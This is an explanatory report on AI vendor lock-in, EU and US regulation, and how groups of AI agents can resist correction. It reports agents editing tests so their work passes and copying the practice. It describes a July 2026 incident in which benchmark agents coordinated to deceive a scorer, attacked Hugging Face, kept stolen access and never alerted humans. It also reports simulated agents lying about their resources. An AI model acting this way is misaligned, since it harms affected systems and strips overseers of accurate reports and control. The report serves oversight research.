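Customers who buy models through a cloud company can often change models without changing their cloud contract, but they also become more dependent on the cloud company.

### How often firms change or combine models

The survey evidence is thin, and much of it comes from investors with a stake in the vendors. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical leaders for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*. Only 11% had switched vendors in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor and 23% had changed nothing.

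This is consistent with lock-in but doesn't prove it, because satisfied customers stay too. Menlo also found that customers who changed models mostly wanted better performance and cared less about price. If a vendor keeps releasing better models, its customers may never have a good reason to leave, even if switching were easy.

Using several vendors is much more common than replacing one. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers for *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* and found that 37% used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. In its follow-up survey in early 2026, 81% used at least three model families, though that figure includes firms only testing some of them.

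Most large firms don't seem to depend entirely on one vendor, but a firm with three vendors can still find it hard to leave any of them. The 2025 survey found that firms often choose different models for different jobs, such as one for coding and another for customer service. If the coding model develops a fault, the customer-service model may be a poor replacement, and the firm would still have to adapt its prompts and repeat its tests. The same survey reported that switching was getting harder as firms built agents, since changing the model at one step can disrupt all the later ones. Already having a second contract does save some time and gives staff experience with another model.

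Open-weight models give customers another way to leave a vendor. A customer who has downloaded the weights can run them on its own computers or rent computers from any of several hosts, and the developer can't withdraw or change that copy. In Menlo's 2025 survey, though, open models handled only 13% of firms' AI work, down from 19% six months earlier. To run them well, firms need either staff and hardware or a host they trust, and they may get weaker performance. A hospital that moves to an open model also takes over much of the vendor's job of fixing faults, and it can make corrections itself only if it has people who know how.

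### OpenAI and Cursor

A customer can also lose a vendor without wanting to leave. Cursor is a coding tool that became popular partly because programmers could choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. SpaceX, which owns the rival model developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. It also said Cursor would not get any future OpenAI models.

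OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says OpenAI made the decision because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. The contract with Cursor also gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, and OpenAI said it had "a new level of accountability" for how customers used its forthcoming Astra model.

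These are serious reasons, because a developer that can't cut off a customer has no good way to stop misuse, and Astra's hacking abilities made misuse more dangerous. But OpenAI also sells Codex, a coding agent that competes with Cursor. The analyst firm IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal made access to models a competitive tool. Both explanations could be true, and Cursor's users couldn't tell how much each one mattered.

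Anthropic did this before OpenAI. According to AI Central's *Access Revoked*, the company restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Two months later, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access too.

OpenAI said it had given the maximum notice in its contract, which was 76 days. The harm from the shutoff would have depended on which parts of Cursor a programmer used. According to OpenAI's help page, people could connect their own OpenAI account, or one with a cloud provider such as Amazon, and keep using the models for chat and for agents running on their own machines. Cursor's autocomplete, cloud agents and automations couldn't use such an account. A team that relied on cloud agents would have had to choose another model or tool.

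Cursor as a company was less exposed. Its co-founder Michael Truell put OpenAI's share of user traffic at about 5%, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*. He also wrote that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure" for its business. The 5% figure comes from a party to the dispute, and a small share of traffic can still include work that is hard to move. Even so, offering several models seems to have protected Cursor well. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

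When the planned shutoff date of 12 November arrived, OpenAI instead extended access without setting a new end date, Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs, but neither company has published the details. The financial terms are also secret, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

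OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind. It may have won better terms by threatening to withdraw, which would mean the threat changed the customer's conduct as OpenAI had wanted. It may also have wanted the revenue. Either way, a dispute that programmers had no part in left them unsure for three months which models they would have by winter.

A customer who depends on a vendor's permission has some of the same reasons to avoid criticising it as an auditor who wants access again. Nothing suggests, however, that OpenAI acted because Cursor had criticised it.

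### What the EU Data Act covers

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, is the most ambitious legal attempt to make leaving a vendor cheaper. Its switching rules cover "data processing services", roughly cloud computing, and also apply to foreign providers that serve customers in the EU.

Under the EU Data Act, a contract can't require a customer to give more than two months' notice before leaving. The provider then has up to 30 calendar days to help with the move, though the customer can choose a longer period. The European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026) explains that providers may charge only what switching costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may charge nothing, even for transferring data out. Providers may still bill the cost of transfers to customers who use several services side by side, as many firms do with AI. The law firm Taylor Wessing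 notes that early termination fees can still apply after the 2027 deadline, so a long contract can remain expensive to leave.

Whether these rules cover AI services depends on the product. The Commission says the definition is meant to cover infrastructure, development platforms and software sold over the internet. BCLP, another law firm, thinks software counts only if it offers scalable, configurable computing resources. France Digitale's *Data Act What impact on European SaaS startups and scaleups* (2025) goes further and argues that the Act should exclude software companies that operate independently of cloud providers. France Digitale represents start-ups that would have to comply, so it has an interest in a narrow definition.

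According to Oxford Law Blogs, a legal assistant that only sells research or drafts, and gives customers no control over computing resources, probably falls outside the switching rules. A platform on which customers can bring their own model and configure how it searches their documents is more likely to be covered. If a product runs on a large cloud company's hosted-model service, the rules cover that service. A hospital could therefore have switching rights against the cloud company that hosts its model but perhaps none against a firm that sells it a finished triage assistant.

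Providers of custom-built services face lighter rules and are not banned from charging customers to switch. The Commission stresses that they must still offer open interfaces and export data in a common, machine-readable format. A Council draft from April 2026 would also exempt many customised services under older contracts from most of the switching rules, but not from the limits on charges.

Even where the Act applies, it covers only some of what a customer needs. Customers can take their inputs, outputs and data about their use of the service, but not the provider's trade secrets. They can take "digital assets", such as settings and applications, only if they have a right to use them that doesn't depend on the old contract. Customers probably have no such right to a fine-tuned version of a closed model, because it contains the vendor's weights.

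The duty to help customers achieve "functional equivalence", meaning a comparable result after the move, applies only to infrastructure such as servers and networks, according to the text of Article 30 published by Hannes Snellman. Extending this duty to models would be hard, because no vendor can promise that a rival's model will answer like its own.

If the Act removed the entire $20,000 cost of moving the hospital's records, the vendor could still worsen its terms by up to about $23,300 a month, down from $25,000. The Act would probably remove less than the full cost, because staff would still have to convert the files.

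The Act would also have done little for Cursor's users. Its switching rules protect customers who leave a provider but not those whose provider stops serving them, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*.

Individuals have a separate right under EU privacy law to receive, in a machine-readable format, the personal data they have provided to a company. Regulators read this as covering what a person typed but not what the company inferred from it. An assistant's memory contains both, so a user could be entitled to her messages but not to the summary that made the assistant useful.

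### Open protocols, tests and contracts

Open protocols can reduce the work of reconnecting agent tools when a customer changes vendors. The best known is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in November 2024 and which OpenAI and Google later adopted. It gives models a standard way to find tools, see what information they need and call them. Connecting 5 models to 8 tools can take 40 separate connectors (5 × 8) without a standard, but 13 adapters (5 + 8) are enough with one, because each model and each tool needs only one.

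A common format for connecting models to tools helps a customer change models without rewriting every connection to its patient records or booking system, but it doesn't make the new model use those tools in the same way. One model might look up a patient's allergies before suggesting a drug, while its replacement suggests the drug first. Common formats for sending requests to models have a similar limit. OpenAI warned on its help page that some model-specific controls may not work through another company's gateway.

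Suppose a protocol cuts the hospital's cost of rebuilding tools from $50,000 to $10,000, and free transfer of records saves another $20,000. The move then costs $240,000 instead of $300,000, and the monthly limit is $20,000. To bring the cost close to half the original, the hospital would also have to spend less on testing.

The hospital could do so by keeping its doctors' verdicts on the 2,000 sample cases in a form that works with any model. If software can score three quarters of the new model's answers against those verdicts, the doctors' review costs $25,000 instead of $100,000. That brings the cost of the whole move to $165,000 and the limit down to $13,750 a month. The newsletter *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) lists tests among the things that can tie a coding team to one provider, which is true if the tests run only on that provider's platform. Tests that the customer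 owns make it easier to leave. They also help the customer notice when an update has made the current model worse, so they are worth the money even if the hospital never leaves.

Contracts can cover some of what remains. The Data Act already makes providers put switching terms in writing, and Pinsent Masons notes that small providers get no exemption from the switching and porting rules. A customer that relies heavily on a model could ask for more:

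- notice of withdrawal at least as long as a move would take, since 76 days is too short for a four-month migration
- continued access to the current version during the move, except where the vendor has evidence of serious misuse
- export of prompts, logs, training examples and stored memory in a documented format
- a cap on early termination fees, with none if the customer leaves over a fault the vendor has failed to fix

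The last term would help correction most because it removes part of the cost of leaving when the vendor deserves to lose the customer. The contract should name an outside expert to decide whether the fault was real. A large bank might get such terms, but a single clinic would probably have to accept the standard contract unless it bought jointly with other clinics.

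## How groups of AI agents can shut out correction

Better contracts and cheaper switching between vendors put pressure on a vendor to correct its model, which it can usually do by retraining the model or changing its instructions. These fixes are less reliable when many AI agents work together, because each agent also reads what the others write. A new instruction may have less influence than hundreds of messages from agents that already do things another way.

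### How a group comes to follow itself

Consider 200 coding agents that share a file of notes. Their instructions tell them to repair faulty programs and never to edit the tests that check the repairs. The group could stop following the second rule in four steps:

1. **Agents read one another's output.** An agent that can't repair its program looks in the notes for help. A language model receives both its instructions and its peers' notes as text. Developers train models to give instructions priority, but the training doesn't always work.
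2. **They copy what seems to work.** One agent edits a test, the test passes, and the agent records a success. Others with the same difficulty try it too.
3. **They treat agreement as evidence.** An agent that checks whether this is allowed now finds twenty examples and no objections.
4. **They pass the result to newcomers.** An agent summarises the notes and lists test editing as a known fix. New agents start from the summary.

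All of this can happen without any intention to resist. If the owner notices and posts a reminder, that reminder is one message among hundreds. If the old notes stay in place, agents that start next week may copy them again. Correction can therefore fail at the last of the five stages, even after the owner has decided to act.

The third step is especially misleading when the agents are copies of one model, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. A standard formula in statistics gives the number of independent opinions that n equally correlated opinions are worth:

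n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two of them. With 500 agents and an invented correlation of 0.2, n_eff is about 5. An agent that treated 500 votes for a practice as independent would overestimate the evidence about a hundredfold.

### Shared conventions and committed minorities

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, simulated groups of 24 agents to see whether they would settle on a convention without anyone proposing one. In each turn, the software picked two agents at random and asked each to choose a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained points if they matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five turns, and its prompt didn't mention that it belonged to a group.

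The researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama. With every model, the whole group came to use a single name, and all groups except those using the oldest Llama did so by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some names won more often than others, even where individual agents had shown no preference on their first turn. The researchers traced how this happened in a simpler game with two names, M and Q. Agents with one history of two failed turns chose M 85% of the time, but agents with the mirror-image history chose Q only 45% of the time. Small asymmetries like this appeared by the third turn, and repeated interaction turned them into a group-wide preference that a test of single agents without any history would have missed.

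Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had long agreed on a name and added agents that always used the other one. The whole group switched if there were enough of these committed agents, but with fewer it ended up divided. The threshold depended on the model and the name, and was higher when the group favoured the name being replaced. Similar experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%.

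A simple calculation shows why such a threshold exists. Let c be the share of committed agents and x the total share using the new name. Assume that every other agent adopts whichever name at least three of its last five partners used. The group settles where

x = c + (1 − c) × f(x), with f(x) = 10x³(1 − x)² + 5x⁴(1 − x) + x⁵

In this model, an uncommitted agent adopts the new name if at least three of five random partners use it. If 10 agents in 100 are committed to the new name, they win over about one other agent. If 20 are committed, each convert makes further converts more likely, until all 100 use the name. The tipping point under this rule is about 16.5% committed agents, but a real language model's behaviour is more complex.

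This was a simulation with arbitrary names, and the agents had no instruction to prefer one. It shows that groups of models can form and overturn habits through local contact alone, but not that a group's habit can override an explicit rule.

### Drift in mixed groups

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns of ten AI agents each for 15 days. The researchers work for Emergence AI, which built the simulation. The agents had memories, jobs and more than 120 tools, and they could vote on new laws. Explicit rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the agents had tools for all three.

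Four of the towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The researchers compared how often each model's agents broke the rules in a single-model town and in the mixed one.

| Model | Share of actions that broke a rule in a single-model town | Share in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
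| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift" and conclude that an agent's conduct depends partly on the agents around it. They warn that a model that is safe alone may behave unsafely among others. Their figures give that warning little support, because the largest change by far was Grok's improvement, and Claude's increase came from three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent.

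Chance could also explain some of the differences. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town broke rules in 0.6%, 3.1% and 7.8% of their actions. They shared a model and neighbours, yet their rates varied more than Gemini's average did between towns. The Grok town lost all its agents within four days, so its rate is hard to compare with one from a longer run. The table shows one run per town, although the researchers report that the broad pattern recurred in other runs.

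The study still gives a good reason to test groups as well as individual models. Testing only the Grok town would have led to an estimate of Grok agents' violations in the mixed town that was about ten times too high.

Evidence is thinner outside simulations. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) studied 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 agents on Moltbook, a live social network for AI agents. It found language that might prompt another agent to act, such as "run", "must" or "how to", in 18.4% of posts. Replies to those posts were more likely to include a warning than replies to other posts. Across all comments, though, endorsements outnumbered warnings, and most comments were neither.

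The warnings suggest that agents don't accept every instruction they read. But the study counted keywords, so "use a warm greeting" would qualify as an instruction, and a reply could contain the word "risky" without objecting to anything. The dataset also had so few comments that at least 85% of its posts had no recorded reply. Manik and Wang could not see whether any agent carried out an instruction, or whether a warning stopped one from doing so.

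### Matching behaviour is weak evidence of a norm

Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) argue in *Behavior is Not Enough* that most agents in a group may behave alike without sharing a norm, because the same behaviour could come from imitation or from each agent's own incentives. In their definition, a norm also requires shared expectations about what others do and what one ought to do.

They tested this in a simulation of a public goods game, a standard experiment on cooperation. Twelve agents played 20 rounds in groups of four. Each agent received 10 points per round and chose how many to put into a common pot. The software multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally:

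payoff = 10 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions

An agent gets back only 0.4 points for each point it contributes, so a selfish agent contributes nothing and keeps its 10 points. If all four agents contribute everything, each ends with 16.

After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent what contribution was typical and what was socially acceptable. Agents came to agree more closely about what was typical than about what was acceptable. In the groups that could talk before contributing, the average spread of answers fell from 0.85 points to 0.10 for typical contributions and from 1.01 to 0.32 for acceptable ones. When the researchers later disrupted the groups, expectations recovered faster than contributions did.

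The cause of a group's behaviour affects how its owner can change it. If agents are imitating one another, removing the bad examples may be enough. If each agent is responding to how the company scores its work, the bad behaviour will keep returning until the scoring changes. If the agents share a view of what is acceptable, new agents may pick it up even after both fixes. An auditor who only observes that the agents now comply can't tell how long they will keep complying.

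Simply asking about expectations raised contributions by 0.58 to 1.39 points, depending on the model, so the measurement changed the behaviour. The answers are also only text generated by a model, and the researchers don't treat them as human-like beliefs. They tested four small models with ten runs per condition, and larger models might behave differently.

### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

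The Hugging Face breach is the best evidence of what a large group of capable agents does outside a designed experiment. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the ExploitGym hacking benchmark, and each was supposed to work alone. METR and Redwood reconstructed how some of the agents came to work together, though the terms of their investigation limited what they could examine.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a message asking other agents for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

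The agents passed their work to newcomers almost exactly as in the coding example. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task and a larger budget, and the first agent gave it a file of notes. The newcomer wrote that it didn't need to repeat a check because its predecessor had already done it. The newcomer then became a leading organiser and sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

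The agents also shared a belief, based on a paper about the benchmark, that an automated scorer would examine their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, but hundreds of agents worked on ways to deceive the scorer. Their search for information about it led to the attack on Hugging Face.

On 11 July, after one agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. The higher figure is based on the 533 agents that investigators counted as active on the board in the peak period, and it may include some that took part only briefly. About 700 agents joined the attack in all.

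Those 533 agents were not a random sample of the agents OpenAI had launched. Only a small minority used the board, and many of those had started looking for ways to cheat before they found it. The 90% figure describes agents that had already joined an unauthorised group, so it doesn't predict what a typical agent would do.

Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted this, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent concluded that the activity was malicious and refused. Another chose not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using its stolen access.

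The group sometimes restrained its members. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but asked the board for consent first. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. Agents on the board also quickly rejected a peer's mistaken prediction about when their computing environments would reset.

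None of the agents tried to tell a human, and in about 1,300 transcripts the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of those agents wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it, but they did not look for a way. Others reported problems to the message board and treated it as the authority. Some of the activity records were unreliable, so the investigators could not rule out that they had missed something.

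### Engineering failure or group influence

A simpler account of the July incident doesn't involve social norms. OpenAI gave many agents impossible tasks, failed to keep them apart, and left them no obvious way to report a problem. Copies of the same model with similar tasks would likely try similar things, whether or not they influenced one another. On this view, the company needed tasks that could be completed, effective isolation, and strict limits on what each agent could access.

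Some evidence fits this account well. On 6 July, before the main incident, OpenAI moved to a fresh system, which it says erased earlier messages. Agents were leaving messages again by 8 July, so they don't seem to have learned the practice from old posts. In an AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, 97 cited gaining access to the scorer or information about it as a reason. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. Agents could have several reasons, and the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully.

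Other evidence suggests that agents do influence each other. On 9 July, one agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. Several hours later, another agent apparently reinvented the idea. A third mailbox appeared about eight hours after that. Within minutes, another agent examined it, decided to adopt the convention, and set up its own. The first two mailboxes seem to come from similar models having the same idea, but the fourth is plainly an imitation.

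Agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. One agreed to do this but then hesitated, and a second agent urged it to keep its commitment. The first agent apparently went ahead, though it had little to gain in its own score. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so such behaviour could be partly a result of that training.

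The engineering account better explains why the agents began to cheat, while influence between agents helps explain how hundreds of them turned to one target within hours. To separate these explanations, OpenAI could give copies of the same agent the same tasks, showing half of them the full message board and the rest a version with no mention of the attack. If both halves attacked equally often, influence between agents would explain little. Outsiders can't run this test on the main model because OpenAI has deactivated it.

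Even if group influence was strong, developers can reduce it by changing what agents can read and do. Akkil and colleagues recommend that the software running the agents block forbidden actions, whatever an agent has read or written. This is more dependable than a written rule, but it covers only actions that someone thought to forbid. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". She argued that agents will be much more capable in six months and will keep searching for holes if they have the same motivations. Companies therefore also need to change the training that leads agents to cheat.

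### Records that agents can't write

If agents can alter the record of what they did, an auditor who relies on that record may never see the flaw. Even an accurate record of their messages isn't enough, because the messages may be false. No agent in Emergence World's Claude town committed theft, violence or arson, but the researchers confirmed 18 cases of deception. In nearly all of them, an agent told others that it had run out of credits and needed help when it still had some. The researchers could confirm that these claims were false because the simulation kept its own ledger of credits.

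Software can make later changes to a log visible by giving each entry a code that depends on everything before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry and H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that is practically impossible to forge. Changing an old entry changes every later code. But anyone who controls the whole log can rewrite it and recalculate the codes, so an outsider has to hold a recent code for comparison. The codes also can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. Checking that requires the recording software to run out of the agents' reach, and preferably a second source, such as a network provider's record of connections.

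The company could keep the log and give an outside custodian only the codes, which reveal almost nothing about the entries. It would open the relevant parts of the log during an investigation. If it revised the log after handing over the codes, the custodian would notice.

*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) combines a tamper-evident log with software that looks for harmful changes in behaviour, identifies the agents responsible and adjusts their incentives. In 87,480 simulated runs, half of the violations took 71 steps or fewer to detect. When a tenth of the agents were hostile, the software's top suspect was responsible 97% of the time on average. But the median reduction in compromised interactions was only 11.9%, which would lower a rate of 20% to 17.6%.

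The log therefore seems more useful for establishing what happened than for correcting it. Even that result may not apply to agents like OpenAI's, because Alqithami simulated simpler agents that learn from rewards, and the designers had to define each violation in advance. Software can recognise an unfair division of resources much more easily than a misleading message.

### Testing groups

Evaluators usually test one copy of a model at a time, which can't reveal what happens when hundreds of copies share notes. A group test needs a realistic number of agents and a way for them to communicate. It should also include some impossible tasks, since these led many of OpenAI's agents to cheat.

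Testing every possible group isn't practical. Ten agents drawn from four models can form 286 mixes, and varying their tasks or instructions would add more. Testing each mix for 15 days, one after another, would take almost 12 years. An auditor would have to choose the mixes that a company uses, then add a few unfavourable ones.

Agents in a group also influence one another, so an auditor who runs 1,000 of them together once sees only one independent outcome. Even if ten separate runs all go well, the chance of a bad outcome could still be as high as 26% per run at 95% confidence, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. Group tests therefore need many runs, which makes them expensive, and auditors should probably reserve most of them for systems in which agents can cause serious harm before a person can step in.

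### AI models as investigators

METR and Redwood's investigators used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol for much of their reading, and the copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators wrote that they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI, but Axios reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood half-jokingly called their investigation a "slop-vestigation".

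The analysis agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face under a harmless description, but did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the third agent might have overstated the problem, partly because the submitting agent's peers had approved the change. The reviewing agent was treating the group's approval as permission, as many of the attackers had done.

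GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no specific case of lying in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have detected one. Even without dishonesty, a model can share a fault with the agents it studies if the same training makes both overlook the same thing.

Checking one AI model's analysis with a second is useful only if the second makes different mistakes. If two models each miss 20% of deceptive passages, both will miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but 20% if they miss the same passages. Investigators should therefore use a second model from a different developer where they can. A company may refuse to send confidential transcripts to a rival, but investigators could run an open-weight model on the company's premises.

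A different model's findings still need checking. Akkil and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for deception in their towns. Of 44 cases it flagged in the mixed and Gemini towns, they could confirm only 17. In some of the others, the model had labelled an agent's truthful report of a theft or arson attack as fabrication, so an automated check like this could discredit honest whistleblowers.

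Human investigators can catch some of these errors by reading a random sample of transcripts as well as the passages that the AI selects. They could also insert transcripts known to contain deception and count how many the AI finds. If it finds only 12 of 20, investigators shouldn't assume that the other transcripts it didn't flag are free of deception.

### Agent identification and outside members

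Identification would give each agent a verifiable name linked to its model and operator, which helps investigators see who did what. In the mixed Emergence World town, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 rule violations, so an owner could have removed those two and left the other eight alone. Identification could also show an agent that twenty messages of support came from copies of one model.

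Names that agents give themselves provide much less assurance. Anyone on the July message board could post under any name, and one agent impersonated another by accident. The agents responded by signing some messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 of them had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. Signatures could show that two messages were signed with the same key, but not which company was responsible for the agent. Signing also helped the group coordinate its unauthorised work. To make outside correction possible, the operator should issue the identities, and someone outside the group should be able to revoke them.

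Placing outsiders in the group to question what the others do could help more directly. These might be people or agents with different instructions. Persistent dissent can overturn a convention, as Ashery and colleagues' committed minorities did, and a single message can stop one action, as the objection to the email did. In the simple tipping model, though, a group of 1,200 would need about 200 dissenters to change a settled practice. The agent that refused to join the July attack had no visible effect on the hundreds that did. An attacker could also use a committed minority to push a well-behaved group the other way.

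It would be easier to give a few outside members a direct line to someone with the authority to pause the agents. They wouldn't have to persuade the group, and even one could be enough. They should run on a different developer's model and take no assignments from other agents, because a member that depends on the group for information and approval may start to follow it. The person they warn also has to be free to stop the run when a deadline is close. OpenAI's executives had reportedly been unwilling to let safety concerns delay a deadline.

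## Laws that compel disclosure and inspection

METR and Redwood could investigate the July breach only because OpenAI gave them access, and OpenAI agreed on the questions with them beforehand. An official with legal powers can ask questions that a company would prefer to avoid and can have it fined for refusing to answer. Few governments have such powers over AI developers. The European Union gained them in August 2026, while American states have mostly required companies to report on themselves.

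### What compulsion changes

In the model of access dependence, q (the added chance of losing access) is close to zero for an official with a legal right to return next year, so even a small benefit from publishing an adverse finding is enough to make publishing worthwhile. Officials can still have other reasons to be lenient with a company, such as political pressure or the hope of a job there.

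A law can require disclosure, inspection or both. A disclosure law requires a company to report certain events or publish certain documents without being asked. This is cheap to run, but the company has to notice the event, decide that it meets the legal definition and admit it. Inspectors can find what the company missed or hid, but they have to know where to look. Incident reports help them with that, so the two kinds of law work best together.

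Requiring a company to disclose information or allow inspections does not make it fix anything. For that, regulators need the power to order changes, which the EU has but California's AI safety law does not provide.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and acts through its AI Office. It can go through four steps:

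1. **Request information.** Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and anything else it needs to check whether a developer is complying. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer.
2. **Evaluate the model.** If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through an API or by other technical means, including the source code.
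3. **Order changes.** Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the EU market.
4. **Impose a fine.** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with sales below €500 million.

The Commission has used the first of these powers several times. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on sale. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, describes the Commission's earlier approach as very cooperative.

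The July breach prompted further questions. On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and which had happened in Europe, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told reporters in Lisbon. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies had filed incident reports, but these did not give Brussels complete information, and that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

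The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who said that by early December the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission itself confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It had not fined either company.

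The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate very capable models and allows them to do the tests internally. Virkkunen told the reporters that the Act obliges these developers to use external experts, but NPR reports that it only recommends this. Developers who sign the Code of Practice also promise to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched early and found nobody suitable.

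Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Commission uses it to judge whether signatories are meeting their duties under the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, so they would find it hard to defend skipping outside evaluation without one of those excuses. A developer that hasn't signed can try to show by other means that it complies.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The deadline is 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

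The report needs to include little more than the date and a brief summary. If the developer learns more afterwards, it "may file an amended report", according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, so a badly incomplete first report can remain the only one. The office must review these reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect the company. The state's Attorney General can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

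The bill's sponsors narrowed it to answer opponents, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a critical safety incident as SB 53 (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). New York gives companies 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days under SB 53, but its law does not take effect until January 2027.

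Two California bills from 2025 dealt with the people who check AI companies. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given a developer a stronger defence if someone harmed by its model sued. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would take complaints about their conduct. A register could help expose bad auditors, but neither bill, as introduced, would have forced an unwilling company to admit an auditor.

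### The federal FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which reached the House in July 2026. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and require two kinds of outside check, depending on the size of the company.

A large developer would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it followed its own safety framework. The requirement would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor and developer could not have a financial interest in each other, but the developer would still choose and pay the auditor.

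A company could pass that audit by following a weak framework perfectly. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would therefore also need an "independent verification organization" to judge whether their precautions are adequate. The government would license these organisations and check their funding and independence.

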